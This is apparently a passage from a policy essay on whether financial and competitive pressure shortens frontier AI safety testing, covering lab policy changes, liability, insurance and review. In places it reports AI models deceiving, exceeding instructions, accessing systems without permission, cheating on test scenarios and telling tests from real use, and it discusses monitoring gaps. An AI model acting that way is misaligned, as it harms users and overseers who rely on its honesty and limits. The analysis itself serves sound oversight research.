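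Competition is a weaker explanation for another change in the same document. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said its framework now covered only risks that met five criteria, including being severe and either immediate or irreversible, so it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

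### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy defined levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and it included a commitment to pause development (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up.

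Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the change:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
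- Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. The research organization RAND had described one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer would have better evidence if it waited for the results before releasing its next model. The pace of releases is therefore partly responsible for the uncertainty that Anthropic cites as a reason to drop its commitment.

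Anthropic adds in the policy that a careful company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Gan's race model gives some reason to doubt this, since a lab in the model that slowed down alone still lowered the risk of catastrophe. But the model assumes the lab would continue its safety research, whereas Anthropic argues that a company that falls behind loses its ability to do that research.

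The new policy makes some delays depend on what competitors do. These commitments cover models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
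| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The situations Anthropic lists leave out a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that its commitments don't cover. But a binding promise would matter most in such a race, because that is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners.

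Rivalry is again the best-supported explanation, since Anthropic gave it as a reason. None of the three reasons in the announcement concerns debt or investors. Anthropic's annualized revenue had recently passed $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks, according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. A company growing that fast doesn't have to hurry to pay its bills, but it has a lot to lose from a pause. Anthropic's commercial success may therefore have made the old promise more expensive to keep.

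Anthropic may also have changed its mind about what kind of policy works. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic says no situation had yet arisen in which pausing alone would have made the world less safe, so the revision looks less like an excuse to release a particular model. But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened.

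The timing of an earlier change is more suspicious. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. It began applying those safeguards to its models the same month. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of outside users. This may well be right, but a company that must meet a standard before releasing a model also has a reason to make the standard easier.

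In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the competitive pressure they face because they spent years stalling regulation that would have bound all of them: "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If he is right, competition explains why each company hesitates to slow down alone, but not why no common rules bind them all.

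### What employees say makes it hard to slow down

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort to control the pace of AI development. More than 1,200 people have signed it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" makes it hard to slow down alone.

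The signers work at these companies, so they probably know more than outsiders about what drives decisions there. But their views may differ from those of colleagues who didn't sign. The letter also isn't fully independent of the companies, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

Companies and their staff are also likely to mention competition more readily than money. Saying that a rival would go ahead anyway shifts some of the blame onto the rival, while admitting that a loan or a revenue target prevented more testing would alarm customers and regulators. The lack of complaints about investors is therefore weak evidence that investors don't influence safety decisions.

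The two pressures are also hard to separate in practice. If a rival threatened to take the customers a developer relied on to cover its take-or-pay commitments, an employee would experience this as competition, even if those commitments were what made losing the customers so dangerous.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In 2026, several developers reported that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed such an incident in July and then tightened its controls.

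On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

OpenAI went further on August 18, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behavior) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

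OpenAI's pause shows that a company under heavy financial pressure can still accept a costly delay. OpenAI was spending cash much faster than it had planned and was about to ask investors for more. The research on debt suggests that such a company would be less cautious than one with plenty of money. Yet Anthropic, which had stronger finances, said that same month that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

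This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had just had a serious incident and the two companies' models may not have been equally dangerous. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Both companies were preparing to go public, and another incident could have frightened investors, so investor pressure may have favored caution in this case.

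The incident also revealed that OpenAI had not been monitoring all of its riskier work. It had concentrated on a few kinds it considered most dangerous, and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all such training and testing of its more capable models. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

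We don't know whether OpenAI had left this work unmonitored to save computing power or because it misjudged the risk. The saving could be large. In the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion of chips, the chips used for research cost about $202 million a week. If half of them were running models that needed monitoring, the monitoring would cost about $20 million a week. Delaying a release by a week costs about the same if an older model keeps serving customers, but monitoring costs that much every week. A shortage of chips therefore puts pressure on safeguards as well as on release dates.

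According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The launch therefore came no more than five weeks after the first warning. We can't tell how much the pause delayed the launch without knowing the date OpenAI originally had in mind.

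### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions.

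OpenAI tested a model, didn't like the results and gave up the release in the same month that it was trying to raise $30 billion. This is the strongest sign of restraint in the record. Altman had said two weeks earlier that focusing on safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

However, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and two other GPT-6 models the previous week. OpenAI could keep using its chips to serve those models until a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Its revenue was flat in the two months before that release, possibly because it lost sales without GPT-6.1. But customers were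 slow to adopt GPT-6.2, so GPT-6.1 might not have added much revenue either.

Customers would also have noticed many of GPT-6.1's faults, since a business that lets an agent handle its email doesn't want one that lies or opens files without permission. OpenAI would give better evidence that it puts public safety ahead of sales by withholding a model that customers would have liked but that endangered other people.

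Government pressure may also have contributed, since a company that expects officials to intervene has a reason to hold back a troublesome model itself. OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In June, the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

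OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This is believable after the August pause and the loss of GPT-6.1. But OpenAI benefits from looking careful, and it released several major models between September and November. Checking the claim would require its original release schedule.

### What outside checks found

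Companies' accounts of their own caution are more convincing when outsiders can examine the evidence. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

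So the low risk may not last as models become more capable. That also weakens Anthropic's argument in August that good safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company might withhold such examples for security reasons or because they are embarrassing.

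METR's review doesn't show whether Anthropic cut corners, because METR compared Anthropic's evidence with the evidence needed to be confident, not with what Anthropic would have produced under less pressure. Anthropic's monitoring might be weak because the company hurried, or because nobody yet knows how to monitor such models well.

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents from several developers cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The last column converts each result into a number of scenarios. A model would get that score if it cheated every time in that many scenarios and never in the others, with each scenario counting equally.

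| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Equivalent number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 15.7 |

Companies with richer parents did not consistently have safer models in these results. OpenAI had the best score, although it was losing the most money relative to its sales of the companies whose accounts we can compare. Google's models did worse, even though advertising and other businesses pay for most of its chips. xAI can draw on SpaceX's money, but its model cheated in about half of the runs. The parent's wealth also can't explain the gap of almost 55 percentage points between the two Google models, since the same company made both.

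The differences between the top three models could easily be due to which scenarios Gray Swan picked. Suppose a model always cheats in 4% of the situations it might meet and never in the rest. If we drew 25 of those situations at random, the model would have a 36% chance of cheating in none of them (a score of 0%), a 38% chance of cheating in one (4%), and a 26% chance of cheating in two or more (8% or higher), so the same model could come first or third by luck. Running each scenario more often wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of scenarios.

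The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is too large for that explanation, so the bottom two probably cheat much more in situations like these. But we can't tell from this whether their developers tested less. A developer might test a cheap model thoroughly, find that it cheats and sell it anyway. Even with a thousand scenarios, we could compare only four companies, and they differ in training methods and staff as well as finances.

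### Data that would identify an effect

Researchers would need to know how long and how thoroughly a developer tested each model. The most useful measure of time would be the number of days from when a model was ready to test until it was released. Researchers would also need a separate count up to the start of internal use, since a powerful model can do damage before any customer sees it. The number of days isn't enough by itself because automation makes tests faster, so they would also need to know how much computing power and staff time went into testing, what problems testers found, and any recommendations that managers overruled.

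Safety spending is just as hard to see. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate suggesting that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. But headcounts leave out computing, and a company that uses a fifth of some of its computing power for monitoring could be spending a lot on safety with few people. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety spending, because work that makes a model follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales.

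With those records, several comparisons could help to separate the causes:

- **Payments that contracts fixed years earlier.** Anthropic's average yearly commitments rise sharply after September 2027. If its tests become shorter then, and those of developers without such an increase do not, fixed payments would be a likely cause.
- **Chip rental prices.** A sudden rise makes idle chips more expensive for everyone, but should matter most to developers that have to leave chips idle during tests.
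- **Surprise releases by rivals.** If developers shorten tests that are already under way when a competitor launches early, rivalry is the likely reason.
- **Funding rounds and share sales.** Tests that shorten just before a company raises money, and lengthen afterwards, would point to investors' expectations. This evidence would be weaker, because companies choose when to raise money and may wait until they have a good model to show.

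The small number of developers would remain a problem. Suppose researchers had records of 50 releases, half of them made under financial pressure, and that testing times typically varied by 20 days for other reasons. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if pressure shortened tests by about 16 days. If most tests last a week or two, pressure could not shorten them by that much. Releases by the same company also resemble each other, so the 50 releases would provide less information than 50 independent ones. Records of the many minor updates between major releases would help, especially if they included the release date managers had planned before testing began.

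## Liability, insurance and financial reserves

Researchers may need years to find out how much financial pressure shortens AI safety tests. Lawmakers can act sooner by making firms pay for more of the harm their products cause, which makes testing more valuable to a firm whatever its reason for hurrying.

### Paying for more of the harm

The table extends the earlier release example, in which each week of testing avoids half as much harm as the week before. The firm stops testing when another week of delay would cost it more than its share of the harm that week would avoid.

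| Firm's share of the harm | Weeks of testing if delay costs $8,000 a week | Weeks of testing if delay costs $15,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 4 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 |

At the lower delay cost, raising the firm's share from 10% to 100% lengthens testing from one week to four and cuts the avoidable harm left in the product from $100,000 to $12,500. Most of the benefit comes from the increase to 40%, which adds two of the three extra weeks. Going from 70% to 100% adds no testing time.

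The firm's decision depends only on its delay cost divided by its share of the harm, so a tenfold rise in one cancels out a tenfold rise in the other. Liability could therefore offset a lot of pressure from expensive equipment or impatient investors.

Even under full liability, firms have an incentive to release before their rivals. Suppose $7,000 of the $15,000 weekly delay cost is profit from customers who would go to a rival. The rival gains that $7,000, so a week's delay costs society only about $8,000. Four weeks of testing would be best for society, but the firm stops after three because each week of delay costs it the full $15,000.

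### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm can't pay more in damages than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. Similarly, a firm worth $10 billion treats a $100 billion disaster as a $10 billion one. A precaution that would remove a 0.1% chance of that disaster is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the firm.

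Debt widens the gap. Owners who have borrowed $8 billion against the firm's assets have only $2 billion of their own to lose, so the precaution is worth $2 million to them. In bankruptcy, lenders who hold collateral also usually get paid before accident victims.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose the precaution costs $40 million and lowers the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the $10 billion firm only $10 million, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, the firm takes the precaution because doing so frees it from liability altogether, which saves 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million.

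This works only if courts can tell how much care was due, which is difficult when AI developers disagree about what testing is adequate. It also fails if the firm is too small. A firm worth $3 billion would save only $30 million by taking the precaution, so it would skip it under either rule.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, but that such a claim might bankrupt many of the startups. Anthropic's ability to pay was then in doubt, but its cash has since grown to several times that amount. That money might not last after a disaster, because customers could leave while Anthropic still had to pay for the computing it had committed to buy.

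Trout concludes that a lack of assets isn't the industry's main problem. Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because they also care about future profits and winning what they see as a historic race. This seems right for a $20 billion accident, but a much larger one could exceed the assets of even the richest developers.

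### When medical devices moved from review to lawsuits

The best evidence on whether liability can replace regulation comes from medical devices. The FDA usually requires approval based on clinical evidence for Class III devices, the lighter 510(k) process for Class II devices, and only registration for most Class I devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studies what happened when the FDA moved established types of device to a lower class.

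The FDA moved 12 device types in the study, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It moved a larger number, including ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Manufacturers found the timing hard to predict, and the contact lens decision took nearly ten years.

Rogers compared these devices with three other groups: devices with similar records that stayed in their class, devices with similar medical uses, and devices that the FDA moved in the same way later. The table shows how yearly reports of harm per device type changed relative to each group. An asterisk marks statistically significant results at the 5% level.

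| | Reports a year before the move | Change relative to devices with similar records | Relative to devices with similar uses | Relative to devices moved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II: hospitalizations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| Class III to II: deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| Class II to I: hospitalizations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
| Class II to I: deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

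Rogers reports no significant overall rise in serious adverse events after device types moved from Class III to Class II. This is weak reassurance, because hospitalizations did rise significantly relative to devices with similar records, and the other two estimates are about as large but less precise. However, manufacturers submitted about four times as many new devices after the move, so more patients may have been using them. Rogers could not calculate the risk per use because too few of these device types could be linked to medical procedures.

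After devices moved from Class II to Class I, serious events declined relative to the comparison groups. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. The deregulated devices had only 0.14 reports a year to begin with, so for the relative decline to be 1.77 a year, reports about the comparison devices must have grown, and the deregulated devices must have avoided most of that growth. For the device types that Rogers could link to procedures, adjusting for the number of procedures gave a similar result.

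Rogers's main explanation for why less regulation made devices safer is that manufacturers lost a legal defense. In the 1990s, makers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing they had complied with FDA rules. Class I devices had no such protection, so moving a device from Class II to Class I exposed its maker to more lawsuits. Moves from Class III to Class II left the defense in place.

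Two further results support this explanation. Larger firms, which have more to lose in court, responded more and had larger reductions in serious events. Among the largest listed firms, the chance of filing at least one safety-related patent rose by more than 150%. In 2015, the FDA deregulated another set of devices whose makers had already lost the defense, and Rogers found no improvement in safety.

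Large firms might also have had better engineers, and the devices in the 2015 group may have differed in other ways. Still, the two results together fit Shavell's theory better than the idea that deregulation itself improves safety.

The findings apply to mature products with fairly low risks, because the FDA chose devices with good safety records. Rogers estimates that the share of reports involving serious events fell only for device types that had existed for about 30 years before moving from Class III to Class II, or about 63 years before moving from Class II to Class I. Those ages are rough, but frontier AI models are far younger. Their developers are still discovering how they fail, which is when Rogers expects lighter review to be most dangerous.

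### How lawsuits affect new products

Making firms pay for harm could also slow the introduction of useful products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same kind. Competitors that made the same kind of device also slowed down, but less.

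The slowdown was temporary and did not spread to other kinds of device. Companies kept filing patents at the same rate, so they seem to have postponed new products rather than stopped inventing. Devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

Some of the delay may reflect more careful testing. But lawsuits also take money and managers' time, and they can discourage a company from fixing its product, because plaintiffs may use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A developer that updates its AI model every few weeks could face this problem with each update.

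The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. AI developers replace their models within months, so a court might rule on a model long after its developer has withdrawn it. A manager who worries about this quarter's revenue may give little weight to a payment years away.

Lawsuits also depend on people finding out about the harm. For about 20 years, the FDA kept reports on around 100 categories of device in a database that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were publicly available substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. A company that reports problems late can therefore reduce how much of the harm it pays for, as well as delay the repair.

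### Remedies for firms that can't pay

Governments can require a firm to buy insurance, make it hold more assets, or make its lenders or parent company liable too. The table applies these remedies to the firm with $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. It shows how much the firm and any liable parent would gain from a precaution that lowers the chance to 0.9%. The precaution is worth $100 million to society.

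| Requirement | Value of the precaution to those who would pay |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| $20 billion of insurance, with a premium that falls if the firm takes the precaution | About $30 million |
| $20 billion of insurance, with a premium that stays the same | $9.8 million |
| $20 billion of additional assets | $30 million |
| Liability for a parent company with another $40 billion | $50 million |

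Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance works well only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer can see this, the firm earns a lower premium by taking the precaution. Otherwise, the firm pays a $200 million premium whether or not it takes the precaution, and has slightly less left to lose. The effect is much worse for smaller accidents. A firm with $20 billion of cover and a fixed premium would lose nothing from a $15 billion accident, so it would have no financial reason to prevent one.

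An AI insurer could probably check whether a developer monitors its models, but would find it harder to judge how seriously the testers looked for problems. Shavell made the same distinction between safety equipment, which an insurer can inspect, and the quality of workers' training.

**Minimum reserves** put more of the firm's own money at risk and don't depend on an insurer's judgment. Their main drawback is that they exclude small firms whose products would do more good than harm. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but the chance is so small that the expected harm is only $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would be willing to pay for that expected harm.

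Reserves also add to what a firm has to earn back. If investors require 10% a year and the reserve earns 4% in safe bonds, holding $20 billion costs the firm $1.2 billion a year. A developer already short of cash would feel more pressure to bring in revenue, which could offset some of the reserve's benefit.

**Making lenders or parent companies liable** gives someone with more money than the developer a reason to insist on safety. This could matter for xAI, which has a rich parent company, and for Anthropic, whose suppliers Amazon and Google are also investors. Such companies can probably learn more about a developer's safety work than an ordinary bank can. Lender liability could also counteract the cost-cutting that seems to make workplaces less safe after a borrower breaks a loan covenant.

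Lenders who are liable for harm a borrower causes, but can't see what the borrower does, will charge more for loans. That leaves the borrower with less to lose and can make it less careful, so Shavell notes that partial lender liability may be better than full. Suppliers facing liability may also leave the market. Galasso and Luo's earlier research examined DuPont, which supplied material for jaw implants and faced mass lawsuits after the implant maker went bankrupt. Large material suppliers then withdrew, and innovation in other permanent implants fell substantially. Chip and data-center suppliers might also withdraw if they were liable for everything their customers' models did.

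Liability, insurance and financial reserve requirements make the most sense when a product harms people other than its buyers, because buyers who understand the risks already give the firm a reason to make it safer.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance is the most developed of these proposals for AI. It could also counter pressure for short-term results, because premiums turn a possible loss years from now into a cost this year. But insurers don't always reduce risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, collected cases in which they succeeded and others in which they failed.

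US car insurers paid for research on crash safety and published ratings that helped people choose safer cars. Nuclear insurers inspect power plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. In a study of car insurance, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, some insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. This can reduce the insurer's payouts, but it makes future attacks harder to prevent. Insurers also failed to control the risks of asbestos, because claims arrived decades after exposure and premiums did not reflect the danger in time.

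Several conditions make success more likely:

- The insurer has a few large customers that can supply good data, so it can afford to study each one closely.
- The law makes liability clear, so that preventing harm is cheaper than arguing about who was at fault.
- Claims arrive soon after the mistake that caused them.
- Insurers don't compete so hard for business that they charge too little or stop checking.

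Frontier AI meets the first condition because it has only a few major developers, but it doesn't clearly meet the others. Insurers also struggle to reduce losses from criminals, so insurance may do less to reduce harm from people who use AI models for attacks than from accidents during testing.

Trout therefore recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to check the others' safety, because a disaster at one would cost them all money. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owns alone, since the developer would still bear the risk itself.

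Insurance could reduce the incentive to be reckless in a race, but the coverage limit of about $20 billion is a serious weakness. The developer and the victims would still bear most of the losses from a disaster ten times that size. Insurers would also have to set premiums for events that have never happened.

### What insurers cover today

Insurance companies have been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026, US insurers gained access to three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Under the broadest clause, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover injuries, property damage or harms such as defamation arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

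By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these clauses or their own versions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. These records are regulatory filings, not the individual policies mentioned in the headline, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

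Most insurance policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favor, so some of these policies may pay for AI-related losses. But existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, as Trout points out, so the largest AI disasters would mostly be uninsured.

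An insurance exclusion does not necessarily make a company less careful. A rich company that loses its cover has more of its own money at stake. A small company may be unable to pay its victims either way, and it also loses an insurer that might have checked its precautions.

### Product liability law for AI

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market. It covers software, including AI systems, under a form of strict liability. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

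The directive also makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company can be liable for flaws it introduces in an update, or for failing to supply necessary security updates. This weakens the incentive to release a product early and neglect repairs.

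However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to personal property and destroyed personal data. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company would need another legal basis to sue. Developers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can limit that defense. The defense could shield developers from liability for some of the most worrying failures of new AI models. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier.

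In the United States, product liability depends mainly on state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeals court precedent.

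Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors, if they published enough technical information. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

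One US lawsuit directly concerns whether competition shortened safety testing. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch the model before a Google event. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. Such lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal schedules and test records that researchers lack.

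## Approval, outside inspection and shared limits on speed

Liability makes a firm pay only after its product has hurt someone. Governments can also act earlier, by requiring approval before sale, sending in inspectors, making firms report problems, or making all competitors slow down together. These rules counter different pressures, so a rule that makes it pointless to rush a release may do nothing to prevent late reporting.

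### Approval before sale

In the release example, a firm that lost $15,000 for each week of delay stopped testing after two weeks. Suppose an agency won't let it sell the product without results from three weeks of tests. The firm now gains nothing by skipping the third week, whether it is in a hurry because of idle machines, a loan or a rival. But each week that the agency spends reading the results also costs the firm $15,000, so the firm has a reason to press the agency to work faster.

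The drug industry has successfully funded faster reviews. In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for urgent drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for ordinary ones.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals had begun to bunch up in the weeks before these deadlines. The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for those approved at other times (95% interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5).

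FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that, after correcting them, they found no reliable link. Carpenter's team corrected the data and stood by its main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications take longer and may be more likely to run up to the deadline, which would make these drugs riskier whatever the reviewers did. But decisions began to bunch at that point in the review only when the deadlines were introduced, so the FDA would probably have taken longer over some of them without the deadlines.

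The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at most at about 56,000 years. Slow review therefore also does serious harm when the product is useful. Review can also keep products from being developed at all, since manufacturers submitted about four times as many new medical devices after the FDA moved device types out of its strictest class.

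### A 30-day look at AI models

The United States has a weak version of premarket review for AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government review of frontier models before release. A draft had proposed a 90-day window, but after industry pushback the signed version cut it to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

If a developer with $50 billion of chips loses $20 million for each week it has to serve customers with an older model, a 30-day review would cost it about $86 million and a 90-day review about $257 million. If customers also left for three years, those costs would rise to about $750 million and $2.3 billion. Fewer customers would leave if every developer had to wait, because rivals' new models would be late too. Review is therefore much cheaper for a developer when it applies to everyone.

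The American process is voluntary, so it can't stop a determined company from releasing early. It is also confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that helped write the tests, or has seen them, can prepare for them, while its competitors have to guess what they contain.

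Even a compulsory review would catch less in AI than in drugs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Developers also revise their models every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. If a reviewer had to approve every revision, safety fixes would be delayed along with new features. A review before release would also come too late to prevent harm a model causes while only the developer's staff are using it.

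### Who pays the auditor

Inspectors can look inside a company at any time, but they might not report what they find if the company pays them. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much this payment affects reporting. Some polluting factories there must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves.

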